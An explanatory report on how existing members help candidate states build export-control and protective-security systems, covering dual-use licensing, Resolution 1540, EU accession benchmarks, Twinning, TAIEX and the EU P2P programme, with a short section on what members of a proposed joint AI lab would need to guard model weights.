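# Assistance that helps candidate states meet security and export-control standards

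## What must a candidate be able to do, and what can outsiders supply?

States that want to join a union, an alliance or a technology-sharing arrangement usually have to show that they can keep sensitive goods and information out of the wrong hands. Many cannot yet do so because they lack the necessary law, an office to issue licences, or customs officers who can tell a sensitive machine from an ordinary one. A candidate state is one that has applied to join an institution, or that the institution recognises as a prospective member, but that has not yet been admitted. Existing members sometimes pay to fill these gaps before admission, because a weak member would cause problems for all of them. Capacity-building assistance is the money, training, equipment, legal drafting and seconded officials they provide so that the candidate can do the task itself. The European Union gives it to states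 in line for membership, and the United States gives it to a wider set of countries through the State Department's Export Control and Related Border Security program, or EXBS.

Much of this aid concerns export controls, which are laws requiring government permission before listed goods, software or technology leave a country. Specialists also call them strategic trade controls. They apply mainly to dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. For example, a precision lathe can cut parts for a medical pump or a uranium centrifuge.

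No treaty contains a blueprint for a system to control trade in dual-use items, according to *Elaborating a Strategic Trade System of Dual-Use Items* (Michel, Paile-Calvo and Vella, 2024), a manual for governments building one. Many countries outside the EU have modelled their laws on the European one. The EU's current rules are in Regulation 2021/821 (European Union, 2021), which is a good worked example because any state joining the Union must apply it.

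### A machine tool leaves the country

A newly admitted member state can stop a local manufacturer from selling computer-controlled lathes to a buyer outside the Union only if a law makes unlicensed export an offence, names an authority to grant licences and gives officials power to inspect and seize goods. The Chaudfontaine Group's *A Reviewed W3H Methodology* (2026), a guide by a think tank of officials, academics and industry specialists, recommends putting scope, mandates and penalties in the main statute and the technical lists in secondary rules, which a government can update quickly. The statute alone takes a fair amount of drafting. *The Strategic Goods Control Bill, 2026* (2026), posted by the Kenyan parliamentary monitor Mzalendo, has separate clauses on administrative appeals, entry without a warrant, the cost of storing seized goods and voluntary disclosure by exporters.

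Whether the lathe needs a licence depends first on the control list, the official list of items that require one. The European list has ten categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace, and its entries set engineering thresholds. A lathe is covered if it can coordinate two or more axes at once to cut a contour and can return to the same position within 0.9 micrometres along an axis shorter than one metre. A special-purpose machine that makes only crankshafts or dental prostheses is exempt. Decisions on what to list follow internationally agreed controls, according to the European Commission's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025). Groups of supplier states, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement, negotiate those controls, including these thresholds. Member states can add items of their own, and Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use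 control lists* (2026) notes that other members may then require licences for those items too.

When a company exports a lathe, it classifies the machine and the licensing office checks the classification. Someone in that office has to compare the machine's data sheet with the control list and notice when the data sheet is wrong. The Chaudfontaine Group calls this a complex and highly technical task for which authorities may need scientists or engineers. South Korea assigns the task to a separate agency.

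The firm then applies for a licence, with a technical description, the commercial papers and a statement from the buyer about what the lathe is for. Officials check whether the buyer is a distributor in a free-trade zone, has ties to a defence ministry or has almost no public record. They also check whether the shipping route is odd and whether the purchase fits what the country's industry could plausibly use. The ministries of trade, defence and foreign affairs usually have a say, along with customs and the intelligence services. Under the European Union regulation, the office must also look up whether another member has refused an essentially identical sale and, if so, consult that member before deciding. A licence is valid throughout the Union's customs territory, so the lathe can leave through Rotterdam or Hamburg on a licence issued in the new member's capital. The Dutch and the Germans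 therefore have good reason to care who issues it.

Suppose the lathe repeats its position only to within 1.2 micrometres, which puts it outside that threshold. It may still fall under a catch-all control, which requires a licence for an unlisted item when its end use or user is suspect. Under the European Union's version, an exporter needs a licence if the authority informs them that the item may be for weapons of mass destruction or missiles, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or for weapons that were exported illegally. An exporter who already knows of such a use must report it. This is probably the hardest step for a small administration, because the item is not on any list and someone has to know about the buyer. Catch-all controls also let authorities control new technology before it is listed. The Chaudfontaine Group gives the example of quantum technology, which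 authorities first controlled case by case in this way.

At the border, the exporter must prove to customs that it holds the licence. If officers suspect that the licensing office overlooked something, or that circumstances have changed, they can hold the shipment and consult that office. Under European Union rules, the office has ten working days to answer, or thirty in exceptional cases. If it doesn't reply in time, customs must release the goods, so understaffing can let a suspect machine through. Later checks include a visit to the buyer's factory to see whether the lathe is there, and audits of the exporter's records, which the firm must keep for at least five years.

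If the lathe turns up in a missile plant, customs and prosecutors have to build a case. Customs must preserve evidence in a form a court will accept, and prosecutors must understand the technology well enough to explain to a judge why a micrometre matters. The enforcement guide described in the World Customs Organization's *Flash Info* has an annex on investigating suspected violations, including the difficulties peculiar to strategic goods. The regulation lets each state set its own penalties, but they must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".

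### A design file leaves by email

If the same firm emails the production drawings for its listed lathe to a subcontractor abroad, it makes an intangible technology transfer, which is the export of controlled knowledge or files without a physical shipment. Teaching and travel can also transfer controlled knowledge. Under European Union rules, exporting includes emailing software or technology to people outside the Union, making it available to them on a server, or describing it to them over the telephone. The drawings need a licence if they are "required" to develop, produce or use a listed item. The rules exempt information in the public domain, basic scientific research, and the minimum a licensed buyer needs to install, run and repair the machine. The firm may therefore send the operating manual with a licensed lathe, but it needs a separate licence to send the production drawings.

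A candidate can have excellent scanners at every port and still be unable to stop sensitive technology from leaving by email. Customs officers do not see these transfers, so control depends on whether the firm marks files and screens recipients before an engineer sends anything, and whether it keeps a register that an inspector can read later. Universities are in the same position and are often less used to secrecy. American law goes further and treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export", as the Chaudfontaine Group explains.

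### What security standards add

Export controls govern what firms and universities may send abroad. Security standards, or protective security, govern how the state and its contractors guard their own secrets and those that partners have entrusted to them.

A candidate state must first be able to vet people. Before anyone sees secret material, an agency checks criminal records, debts and foreign ties to judge whether somebody could bribe or blackmail the applicant. A successful applicant gets a clearance up to a stated level, which lapses unless the agency renews it. The state needs a law that gives investigators access to the relevant records, and investigators who can reject applicants with political connections.

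States grade documents by the damage their disclosure would do. The grade determines who may read a document, where they may store it, how they may send it, and who logs and destroys the copies. The state that produced the document normally keeps the right to decide who else receives it. Buildings need zones, locks, guards, alarms and rules for visitors. Networks need encryption, access logs, separation from the public internet and an authority that tests them before they carry classified material. Private contractors who handle this material must follow the same rules.

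Export licensing depends on vetted staff and secure networks. European Union members tell one another about refused licences and suspicious buyers, and EU regulation requires them to do so by secure electronic means. Other governments have good reason to withhold this information from a licensing office with unvetted staff and an untested network.

### Resolution 1540

Every state, candidate or not, already has a legal duty to run export controls. The UN Security Council imposed it in *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, which it adopted on 28 April 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows the Council to bind all members. The Council acted partly because of the discovery of the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer whose suppliers had served the nuclear programmes of Libya, Iran and North Korea.

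The resolution covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, their means of delivery and related materials, and is aimed chiefly at terrorists and other non-state actors. Paragraph 3 obliges states to account for, secure and physically protect such items, police their borders, and maintain export and trans-shipment controls with end-user checks and penalties. Paragraph 6 calls on them to develop control lists where necessary. The resolution contains nothing on vetting staff or classifying documents, so those requirements come only from the rules of the institution a candidate wants to join. The export-control duty is also vague, because the measures must be "appropriate" and "effective" and the UN Security Council defined neither word. Michel and colleagues argue that governments filled the gap with the supplier groups' guidelines, and that the resolution made those groups respectable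 to developing countries, some of which had regarded them as cartels.

Paragraph 7 recognises that some states lack the laws, experience or resources to comply, and invites states "in a position to do so" to offer assistance in response to specific requests. Offering this help is voluntary, although every state must comply. The 1540 Committee, the Council body that oversees the resolution, passes requests on. Its *What's New?* page shows that Benin and Guatemala submitted requests in July 2025.

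Progress on implementing Resolution 1540 has been slow. Nearly 22 years after the resolution, six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations had export-control legislation, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. At a Security Council briefing in March 2026, several members complained of uneven capacities and limited access to technical assistance, though they held that the main responsibility lies with national governments. Security Council Report (2026), an organisation that follows the Council's work, noted that month that members had yet to decide who would chair the 1540 Committee. The committee's mandate runs to November 2032, and it calls full implementation "a long-term task".

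### What outsiders can and cannot supply

Money and instructors can provide a good deal of the chain. In a 2008 factsheet EXBS gave a fairly complete inventory:

- help with drafting laws and regulations, which dozens of countries had received;
- training for licensing officers, customs and border guards;
- a licensing software system called Tracker;
- X-ray machines for ports, along with border sensors, vehicles and radios;
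- more than 20 advisers resident at US embassies.

The EU also sends serving officials from its members' ministries to work alongside their counterparts in candidate states. Countries outside the West also provide training. UNODA reports that in February 2026 India trained over 20 officials from nine countries, including Kenya, Mongolia and Viet Nam, at its customs academy.

Even the transferable parts of a control system need to be adapted to each country. Michel and colleagues warn against copying a system from a template, and their cases support this. The Philippines, an archipelago where physical checks on goods are difficult, chose to control the resale of imported dual-use items inside the country as well as exports. A law drafted in Brussels or Washington would probably not have covered domestic resale.

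Political will is harder for outsiders to supply. The Chaudfontaine Group calls it essential, together with sustainable funding, and notes that the UN committee's checklists set out what a system should contain but not how to persuade ministries to give people and money to a project with no obvious benefit to them. Michel and colleagues suggest presenting controls as beneficial, with minimal and mostly administrative costs. That description is hard to reconcile with the engineers, investigators and specialised prosecutors that a working system needs.

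Willingness to prosecute is even harder for outsiders to supply. Donors can run a mock trial for prosecutors, but they cannot make a government charge a large employer or a state-owned company over a shipment that harmed nobody at home. Donors can also pay salaries, but only until the project ends. By then, an officer who has learned to classify machine tools is worth more to an exporter or a freight company than to the ministry, which loses her skills if she leaves.

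### The joint AI lab

Members of a joint AI lab would face the same demands. Such a lab is a proposed institution through which several states would build or hold advanced AI together, and none exists. The proposals vary, and people often call them a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. They share a core idea, that governments pool money, researchers and computing power and agree on who may use the resulting models. Unlike CERN, which publishes its results, a joint AI lab would have to guard its most valuable ones, the model weights. These are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model, given enough hardware, and nobody can recall the copy. Customs cannot stop weights, just as it cannot stop the emailed drawings, and one badly guarded site would expose what every member had paid for. Advanced chips are more like the lathe. Supplier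 states commonly release sensitive goods only to countries with effective controls on re-export, as Michel and colleagues explain, so a member without such controls might struggle to obtain chips for a data centre. A state that sent only money and researchers, and held neither weights nor chips, would need much less, chiefly a way to vet the people it sent.

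## How does the EU prepare candidate administrations?

The European Union probably has the most elaborate procedure of any institution that prepares states for admission, and it follows a set order. Officials first compare the candidate's laws with the acquis, the body of EU law that a candidate must adopt and apply before it joins. Member governments then set conditions, and EU money and seconded officials help the candidate meet them. The European Commission, the Union's executive, publishes a report on each candidate every year. The stages overlap a good deal. Aid usually starts before negotiations, and a law that passed the first comparison can become outdated during the talks.

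### Screening and benchmarks

Candidates negotiate 33 chapters of the acquis, which the EU has grouped since 2020 into six clusters of related subjects. Screening compares national law with the acquis, subject by subject. Commission officials explain the EU's rules in a first round of meetings. The candidate's ministries then present their own laws in a second round and say how they plan to close the gaps. A ministry that licenses exports of machine tools would have to compare its statute with Regulation 2021/821 and explain the differences, such as a missing catch-all control or a control list several years old. The screening meetings with Ukraine and Moldova in 2024 involved more than 1,700 officials, according to the European Commission's report on its assistance that year.

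The member governments then use the results to set benchmarks, which are conditions a candidate must meet before talks can move on. Opening benchmarks apply before talks on a subject begin. North Macedonia is still working on those for the cluster that covers the courts and public administration, and one of its tasks is a roadmap for administrative reform, according to The Brussels Times' *EU candidates accelerate, but stark contrasts persist in accession progress* (2026). Interim benchmarks apply to the two rule-of-law chapters, Chapter 23 on the judiciary and fundamental rights and Chapter 24 on justice, freedom and security. The EU does not close other chapters until a candidate meets these interim benchmarks.

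Some EU aid goes directly to meeting specific closing benchmarks. In 2024 Montenegro was working on the first closing benchmark for Chapter 5, on public procurement. The Commission sent experts on public-private partnerships in health care, who identified gaps in the law, and Montenegro provisionally closed the chapter in June 2025. The Commission says the mission contributed directly to meeting the benchmark, but it organised the mission and so has an interest in reporting that it helped.

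All 27 member governments must agree to open or close any part of the negotiations, so a candidate can meet the conditions and still have to wait. Ukraine spent much of 2025 in that position because Hungary objected. Closure is also provisional while negotiations continue. When Montenegro closed its chapter on financial control, the official statement included the reservation that the EU "may, if necessary, return to this chapter" (The Brussels Times, *Montenegro closes 13th EU accession chapter but faces challenges ahead*).

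### Where the chapters deal with security

The Commission's country reports split export controls across several chapters. Dual-use goods come under Chapter 30, on external relations, which is mostly about trade policy, development aid and humanitarian aid. Arms exports, sanctions and the protection of classified information come under Chapter 31, on foreign, security and defence policy. Border management is in Chapter 24, together with asylum, police cooperation and organised crime. The customs service, which would stop a suspect shipment at the port, comes under Chapter 29, on the customs union.

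This arrangement makes it hard to judge a control system from the reports. The Commission grades whole chapters, so a candidate with a sound trade policy and a weak licensing office could do well in Chapter 30. A reader would have to find the few sentences on dual-use goods to learn about the problem. No single grade covers the lathe's whole path either, from the licensing officer through customs to the prosecutor.

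Montenegro provisionally closed Chapter 30 in June 2017, but its current law on dual-use exports dates from 2021 and its current control list from 2025, according to *Montenegro #6403 (v.3)* (2025), an entry in the World Trade Organization's register of trade restrictions. Montenegro presumably made these changes to keep up with EU rules. A candidate therefore needs people who can keep revising its rules after the chapter is provisionally closed. The register identifies the law, the list and the ministry that issues licences, which are easier to check from a distance than other parts of a control system.

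The acquis contains fairly few rules on classified information, because vetting and state secrecy remain largely national matters. The EU has binding rules for protecting its own classified documents and concludes security agreements with outside states before sharing them. Some candidates have also had to meet NATO's security requirements. Montenegro, Albania and North Macedonia did so when they joined the alliance, so the EU did not have to build their systems from nothing.

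### From Phare to the next budget

The EU's first fund for the region, Phare, began in 1989 as economic aid to Poland and Hungary and soon spread to other formerly communist countries. By the late 1990s ten of them had applied to join the EU, and the Commission turned Phare into a pre-accession fund, with roughly 30% of its money for building institutions and the rest for investment. The Instrument for Pre-accession Assistance (IPA) replaced Phare and several other funds in 2007 and is now in its third seven-year period.

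Since 2024 the EU has added separate facilities for the Western Balkans, Ukraine and Moldova, which provide loans as well as grants. The table shows the amounts originally planned, in current prices except for Phare, which is in 1999 prices.

| Fund | Period | Planned amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phare | 2000–2006 | about €11 billion | €1.6 billion |
| IPA I | 2007–2013 | €11.5 billion | €1.6 billion |
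| IPA II | 2014–2020 | €11.7 billion | €1.7 billion |
| IPA III | 2021–2027 | €14.2 billion | €2.0 billion |
| Western Balkans facility | 2024–2027 | €6 billion, of which €4 billion in loans | €1.5 billion |
| Ukraine Facility | 2024–2027 | €50 billion, of which €33 billion in loans | €12.5 billion |
| Moldova facility | 2025–2027 | about €1.9 billion, mostly loans | €0.6 billion |

IPA's average yearly budget has risen by about a quarter since its first funding period, but it has probably fallen after inflation. Only part of it reaches the offices that matter for security, because IPA also pays for farm support, transport and environmental works. The Ukraine Facility is far larger than the other programmes, but much of its money is spent on keeping the Ukrainian state solvent during the war.

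The newer facilities also pay differently. Under the Western Balkans facility, a government agrees a list of reforms with the Commission, reports twice a year and receives an instalment after the Commission has checked the results. Montenegro had received two instalments by early 2026 and submitted its third half-yearly report that January, according to Institut Alternativa (2026), a Montenegrin think tank. The Commission then had 90 working days to assess it, so a ministry can't plan its spending with much confidence.

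The EU has not yet decided what will follow IPA III in 2028. The Commission has proposed a budget of nearly €2 trillion for 2028 to 2034, according to the Council of the EU's *The EU's long-term budget for 2028–2034*. The proposal would merge IPA into Global Europe, a single fund for external action worth about €200 billion. About €43 billion of that would go to candidates and the EU's eastern neighbours, with a separate reserve for Ukraine.

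Member governments have been cutting that proposal. In October 2026 Ireland, which held the Council's rotating presidency, proposed reducing the total by 8%, to €1.6 trillion, according to The Irish Times' *EU presidency proposes 8% cut to 2028-2034 EU budget to €1.6tn* (2026). That sum appears to be in constant 2025 prices, which makes the cut look deeper than 8%. The New Union Post's *The new 2028-2034 MFF nego box severely cuts Global Europe* (2026) reports that Ireland's proposal would have cut external action by 17.4%. A month later António Costa, who chairs the summits of EU leaders, circulated a draft that cut the total by 10% and external action by 21%, according to The New Union Post's *Costa's 2028-2034 MFF nego box further cuts Global Europe* (2026).

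Both drafts would therefore cut external action about twice as deeply as the overall budget. If governments spread Costa's cut evenly, the share for candidates and eastern neighbours would fall from about €43 billion to about €34 billion. The leaders discussed the budget at a special meeting on 26 and 27 November, whose agenda also included financing for Ukraine (European Council, 2026). They left without a deal, according to Euronews' *What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?* (2026).

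### Twinning, from request to review

The EU's Twinning instrument pairs a public body in the candidate state with its counterpart in a member state and posts an adviser on site. It started in 1998, under Phare, to help candidates adopt and enforce the acquis. The EU later opened it to its southern and eastern neighbours and, since 2020, to partner countries elsewhere.

Suppose that Montenegro's economy ministry wanted a Twinning project for the office that licenses dual-use exports. (It might well use EU P2P instead, the EU's separate programme for export controls.) The ministry would first approach the EU delegation in Podgorica, and the government and the European Commission would have to agree that Twinning was the right instrument. According to the Commission's *What is Twinning?*, they should look for a mature reform that is already on their shared agenda, that the politicians agree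 on, and that the office's managers want.

The office must also have enough staff to do its own job and work with the visiting advisers. This rule is sensible, since sending advisers to an office that has no one to work with them would waste money, but it disadvantages the smallest administrations. A licensing office of three people may be too small to qualify, even though it badly needs help.

Once the two sides agree, they prepare a project fiche, which sets out the objectives and the mandatory results. Mandatory results are concrete changes the project has to deliver, each with an indicator to show whether it was achieved. For the licensing office, they might be a bill that brings the law into line with the EU regulation, a written procedure for classifying machine tools, and a team able to apply it without help. The Commission wants the results to be realistic within the time and budget,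 which probably steers the drafters towards things a project can control, such as a bill or a training course, and away from convictions for illegal exports.

The Commission then sends the fiche to all the member states and invites proposals. A Dutch or Czech licensing authority could bid alone or as part of a consortium. A Twinning project on corruption in Bosnia and Herzegovina, for example, uses police and anti-corruption specialists from Italy, Lithuania, Austria and Germany. Representatives of the partner country sit on the committee that chooses the winner, so the ministry would have a say in who trains it.

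After the parties sign the contract, two project leaders direct the work, one from the member state and one from the beneficiary. The central figure is the Resident Twinning Adviser, a member-state official who moves to the partner institution and works there full time for the whole project, which can last up to three years. The adviser has a counterpart in the ministry and coordinates visits by other specialists, who run workshops, give advice or train staff. Montenegrin officials, for example, might also spend time in a Dutch or Czech office.

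The European Commission describes Twinning as "learning by doing". A resident adviser can sit beside a licensing officer as she works through a real application and ask why she accepted the manufacturer's data sheet, whereas a trainer who visits for two days seldom sees the application file. The beneficiary must assign its own staff and keep up the new practices afterwards, and the Commission insists that Twinning is not one-way technical assistance.

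The project closes when the work programme ends, and a review follows six to twelve months later. That is long enough that the review can show whether an office has returned to its old habits after the adviser leaves, but too short to show much about staff turnover or whether the government will prosecute an exporter. Smaller jobs can use Twinning Light, which has no resident adviser and lasts up to eight months, or ten in exceptional cases.

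A recent security project in Albania helped the country's Security Academy, which trains the police, gain accreditation. This result is unusually clear because an accrediting body either grants accreditation or refuses it. Many other results are harder to check. For example, the European Commission describes a project with Ukraine's maritime safety authority as reinforcing its capacity to implement the acquis, which could mean almost anything from a new inspection regime to a few seminars.

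The European Commission counted 81 Twinning projects running in 2024, 34 of them new. The Western Balkans and Türkiye accounted for 36% of Twinning, the southern neighbourhood for 32% and the eastern neighbourhood, which includes Ukraine and Moldova, for 24%. A full project commonly has a budget of one to two million euros. At that rate the whole portfolio would cost between €80 million and €160 million over several years, while IPA alone averages €2 billion a year. Lending officials is cheap by the standards of EU aid, but the officials are probably scarcer than the money, and their own ministries have to do without them.

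### TAIEX

The EU provides short-term help through TAIEX (Technical Assistance and Information Exchange). A ministry that wants to know how other countries screen buyers of machine tools can apply at any time for a workshop, an expert mission, a study visit or a review of its draft law. The Commission's headquarters organises the assistance, so member states do not compete for the work and there is no long contract. Only public bodies can apply, not companies.

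| | Twinning | TAIEX |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A partnership between two administrations | Workshops, expert missions, study visits, desk reviews |
| Length | Up to three years | Short events at short notice |
| Resident adviser | Yes, except in Twinning Light | No |
| Organiser | Member states and the partner country | Commission headquarters |
| Activity in 2024 | 81 projects running, 34 new | 901 events |

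Of the 901 events in 2024, 58% took place in enlargement and neighbourhood countries. Around 260 events, or 29% of all events, covered the rule of law, migration and security. One was a workshop on sanctions law for Ukraine, where specialists from member states advised on export controls, tracing assets and dealing with companies linked to oligarchs. Albania had a peer review of its counter-terrorism work, and Moldova had a workshop on information analysis and risk assessment for its police and carabineers.

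TAIEX suits specific questions, such as whether a draft law contains everything the regulation requires. It is much less useful for staff who have read the regulation but still cannot tell a listed machine from an unlisted one, because learning to do that takes supervised practice. TAIEX can sensibly be combined with Twinning. Experts on a short TAIEX mission can identify a gap, a two-year Twinning project can fill it, and experts on a later mission can check a detail before the negotiating chapter closes.

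The European Commission says TAIEX helps candidates prepare for screening, meet their benchmarks and carry out the recommendations in its annual reports. It calls TAIEX "instrumental" in helping Montenegro meet the interim benchmarks for Chapters 23 and 24 in 2024. The Commission therefore organises the help and later assesses the result. Its yearly figures count events (901) and projects, but do not measure whether candidates license exports any better after taking part.

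Many of the specialists now come from countries that once received this aid. Estonian and Slovenian officials showed Bosnia and Herzegovina how to plan the adoption of the acquis, and a Romanian agency helped Moldova write its law on organ transplants. Experts from Croatia, which joined in 2013 and is still the newest member, advised Montenegro on intellectual property, auditing and payment systems, and Ukraine on helping veterans return to civilian life. Marta Kos, the enlargement commissioner, worked on the campaign that explained membership to Slovenians about twenty years ago.

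There are good reasons to use officials from newer member states. A Croatian official may remember which parts of the acquis her ministry got wrong, whereas a French official has probably never had to adopt it all at once. The Croatian can also work in Montenegro without an interpreter. But experience of accession becomes outdated. An Estonian who prepared for entry in 2004 did so under an older export-control regulation, so his current job is more relevant to licensing work than his experience of accession.

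### The 2026 reports

For each chapter, the annual reports separately assess the candidate's level of preparation and its progress over the past year. Preparation has five levels: early stage, some, moderate, good and well advanced. The Commission published the latest reports on 4 November 2026. Montenegro moved up in 21 of the 33 chapters, Albania in 20, Serbia and North Macedonia in only a handful, and Bosnia and Herzegovina and Kosovo in none, according to European Western Balkans' *Montenegro and Albania make strong progress, while others stagnate* (2026).

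European Western Balkans, a regional news site, also converted the levels into numbers from 1 to 5 and averaged them. Montenegro averaged 3.98, up from 3.45 a year earlier, and Albania 3.31, up from 2.8. Serbia and North Macedonia both averaged 3.13, Kosovo 2.11 and Bosnia and Herzegovina 1.67. The averages are useful for comparing countries but would be a poor guide to whether a state can protect classified information. They give fisheries the same weight as border management, and the step from "early stage" to "some" may not equal the step from "good" to "well advanced".

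The Commission can also lower grades, as it did for Serbia in education and culture and in freedom of expression, citing measures the government took during the political crisis and the student protests. It found no substantive progress in Serbia's negotiations and low alignment with EU foreign policy. It called Georgia a candidate "in name only", and Türkiye's talks have been stalled since 2018. Moldova and Ukraine each opened four clusters during the year and have met the conditions for the rest. The Commission proposed one-year roadmaps for both countries and for Montenegro and Albania, The Brussels Times reported.

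Montenegro is the furthest along. It applied in December 2008, became a candidate in 2010 and began negotiations in June 2012. By October 2026 it had opened all 33 chapters and provisionally closed 21 (Council of the EU, *Montenegro*). It provisionally closed two more on 6 November, on the free movement of goods and on food safety (European Commission, *Enlargement*, 2026), and another two on 19 November, on taxation and regional policy (Council of the EU, *Enlargement*, 2026). The government aimed to finish in 2026, and member states are already working on the accession treaty.

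The Commission wants to keep monitoring Montenegro after it joins the EU, according to Euronews' *Commission wants to keep monitoring Montenegro after it joins the EU* (2026). It has done this before with Bulgaria and Romania, which joined in 2007 with unfinished court reforms and stayed under a special monitoring procedure until 2023.

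## How does the EU help states build export controls?

The EU P2P (Partner-to-Partner) programme helps non-member states control trade in dual-use items. It works with Montenegro and Ukraine, but also with Laos, Peru and Zambia, which are not going to join the Union. Its main current project covers 51 countries and territories, but only nine are candidates or potential candidates for membership: Georgia, Moldova, Ukraine and the six in the Western Balkans.

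The EU has good reasons to help the other 42 states. Once a German lathe reaches Singapore, the German licensing office can do little to stop a trader there from reselling it to a missile programme. European exporters also lose less business to foreign competitors if those competitors need licences too.

### Growth since 2004

Published counts of the programme's partners differ, partly because they come from different years. The European Union says the programme began in 2004 with four countries in south-east Europe. A. H. van der Meer and Wolfgang Lehofer, in a chapter of Michel and Lehofer's *Incentives of Europe for Non-Proliferation Outreach Activities* (2017), count three countries in the pilot project, which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute ran. They give the programme 8 partners in 2007–2008, 18 in 2008–2010, 28 in 2011–2013 and 23 in 2013–2014.

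They counted 34 partnerships in 2017. Caponetti, in *Looking for the correlation between EU international trade policy and its dual-use export controls*, counted 32 at about the same time. Michel and colleagues counted over 50 in 2024, a total that seems to include every lasting partnership since the start. The global project and a smaller one for Central Asia, Mongolia and Pakistan together cover 58 places, and both are due to end on 31 December 2026.

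The programme's budget is small for its reach. Van der Meer and Lehofer put its total value from 2005 to 2017 at €35 million, or about €3 million a year. The US EXBS programme had $58.7 million for 2016 alone, though that money also paid for border security and equipment.

The EU therefore has to choose its partners. According to Caponetti, it considers whether a country matters to European security, trades heavily with the EU, makes or ships dual-use goods, takes part in other EU projects and is willing to cooperate. She also noticed that the EU tended to bring Asian countries into the programme before it concluded trade agreements with them, and inferred that the aid serves trade policy. The evidence for this is fairly thin, because the same pattern would appear if the EU preferred large trading partners for both the programme and trade agreements.

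### Who does the work

The European Commission pays for EU P2P and hires others to run it. The Commission writes the terms of each project, chooses a contractor by tender and keeps the final say over activities and spending, as Andrea Viski of King's College London explained in Michel and Lehofer's volume. The main contractor is Expertise France, the French agency for international technical cooperation. Its partners have included the French and German licensing offices, the universities of Liège and Barcelona, and King's College London.

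The German licensing office, BAFA, also runs some projects alone. According to BAFA's *Outreach*, the office coordinates the global project's work in south-east Europe, so the Western Balkan candidates presumably deal mostly with BAFA. About 200 specialists contribute to the various projects.

This arrangement gives partners access to people who handle licence applications for a living. But, as Viski pointed out, a new contractor may bring a new method, which officials in the partner country then have to get used to.

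### From the roadmap to the training room

Work with a new partner country starts with visits. The team studies the country's laws and institutions, then agrees with the government on a roadmap for their joint work. BAFA also calls this an "action plan".

The EU's aims for project 64, which ran from 2017 to 2023, show roughly what a roadmap is meant to achieve. Officials should first learn why dual-use items are risky. They should then be able to stop shipments of listed goods, and of unlisted goods if intelligence points to a problem. Next, they should have a licensing process that lets them catch bad sales before the goods reach the port. Finally, they should be able to investigate and prosecute.

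Legal specialists review existing laws and help draft new ones. For training, the teams use the EU Common Training Toolkit, which has 23 introductory modules, most of them also available online, and eight practical events, according to Expertise France's *European Union Partner-to-Partner Export Control Programme for Dual-Use Goods*. The licensing and customs events combine case studies with an exercise, and another event is an exercise in identifying controlled goods.

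The standard material gives the least coverage to prosecution, the last stage of export control. Prosecution shares one of the 23 modules with enforcement and investigation, and none of the eight standard events is about it, although the team can arrange a separate workshop. The limited coverage is understandable, because a country needs an export-control law before it can prosecute anyone for breaking it.

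The programme can also place an expert inside a national authority. In 2017, BAFA had long-term experts in Jordan and Kazakhstan. Viski thought this fell far short of the American practice of keeping advisers in embassies, and attributed the difference mainly to money.

Caponetti describes the results in Jordan and Kazakhstan as modest. The main achievement in each was a translation of the EU regulation and control list, into Arabic for Jordan and Russian for Kazakhstan. The translations were useful because they let officials update their national lists with changes that the supplier groups had agreed. Kazakhstan also gained a centre for identifying controlled goods and began amending its law.

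### Overlapping offers

By 2017 some partner countries were tired of receiving assistance. Quentin Michel of the University of Liège had taken part in the work for years, and the introduction to the volume he edited with Lehofer calls the results "rather mixed". Some countries had attended seminars since the first phases and were still considering whether to build a control system. Competition between donors made the fatigue worse, because the EU and the United States often offered similar or even duplicate activities.

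Van der Meer and Lehofer described the same problem in more detail. Organisers kept inviting the same institutions, which sent the same people, some of whom were already "over-trained". Agencies in some countries also did not trust one another enough to cooperate. Another seminar on catch-all controls is of little use to a licensing officer if customs will not share information with her.

Overlapping assistance can also confuse the people who receive it. EXBS and BAFA each organised their help under five headings, only some of which matched. Both covered law, licensing and some form of enforcement. EXBS also had a separate heading for cooperation between agencies, while BAFA had one for sanctions. Viski asked whether a ministry that received help from both would know what a complete system looks like.

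Before Croatia joined the EU, it coordinated the donors itself, and its officials arranged seminars with both programmes to avoid duplication, according to a chapter on the country in Michel and Lehofer's volume. After accession, organisers invited the same officials abroad as "EU experts". According to the chapter, this success was due to a few people who stayed in their jobs for years, and progress could slow if they moved, retired or fell ill.

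Donors coordinate more than they used to, at least in South-East Asia. The European Union says EU P2P set up a twice-yearly meeting there with the United States, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Singapore, Germany, the United Kingdom and two international bodies. EU P2P has also worked with EXBS on Viet Nam's first law on dual-use trade, and with Singapore on Brunei's. This coordination should spare officials some repeated seminars, but it also makes it hard to tell which donor's help made a difference.

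The number of separate projects is still large. BAFA alone lists eight that it runs, four for the EU and four for the German foreign ministry. In 2024 Kazakhstan was a partner in three of the EU projects, on dual-use goods, arms exports and the Arms Trade Treaty, although BAFA ran all three.

### Why, who, what and how

The EU's answer to the fatigue was to involve partners earlier in deciding what help they needed. The University of Liège and the Commission's Joint Research Centre developed a method for this in 2017, which takes a government through four questions:

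- why it wants controls, whether to meet its UN obligations, keep weapons from terrorists or gain access to advanced technology;
- who will write and apply the rules, including ministries, customs and exporters;
- what the rules will cover, both the items and activities such as export, transit and brokering;
- how officials will issue licences, inspect goods and punish violations.

A state's reasons for controlling trade affect how it designs its controls. The Chaudfontaine Group explains that Morocco, Serbia and the Philippines decided to control some imports as well as exports for reasons of internal security. Serbia limits its import controls to items on the lists of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

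Van der Meer and Lehofer argued that the redesign should also make training seminars the exception, with more case studies, reviews by fellow officials and longer expert postings. They wanted officials from the most advanced partner countries to act as mentors in their regions. The current global project offers practical exercises, online courses and training for future trainers, but awareness seminars are still among its listed activities.

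Michel's account of the fatigue is credible because his university worked on the programme and had little reason to exaggerate its failures. But the university also helped design the remedy, so its judgment of the remedy is not independent.

The Chaudfontaine Group published a revised method in January 2026, after two Commission-funded meetings. By then most partners had a control system or were building one, so they needed a way to review existing rules as well as write new ones. Governments had also begun to use export controls for more purposes, including human rights and economic security, which can mean keeping a lead in technologies with military uses.

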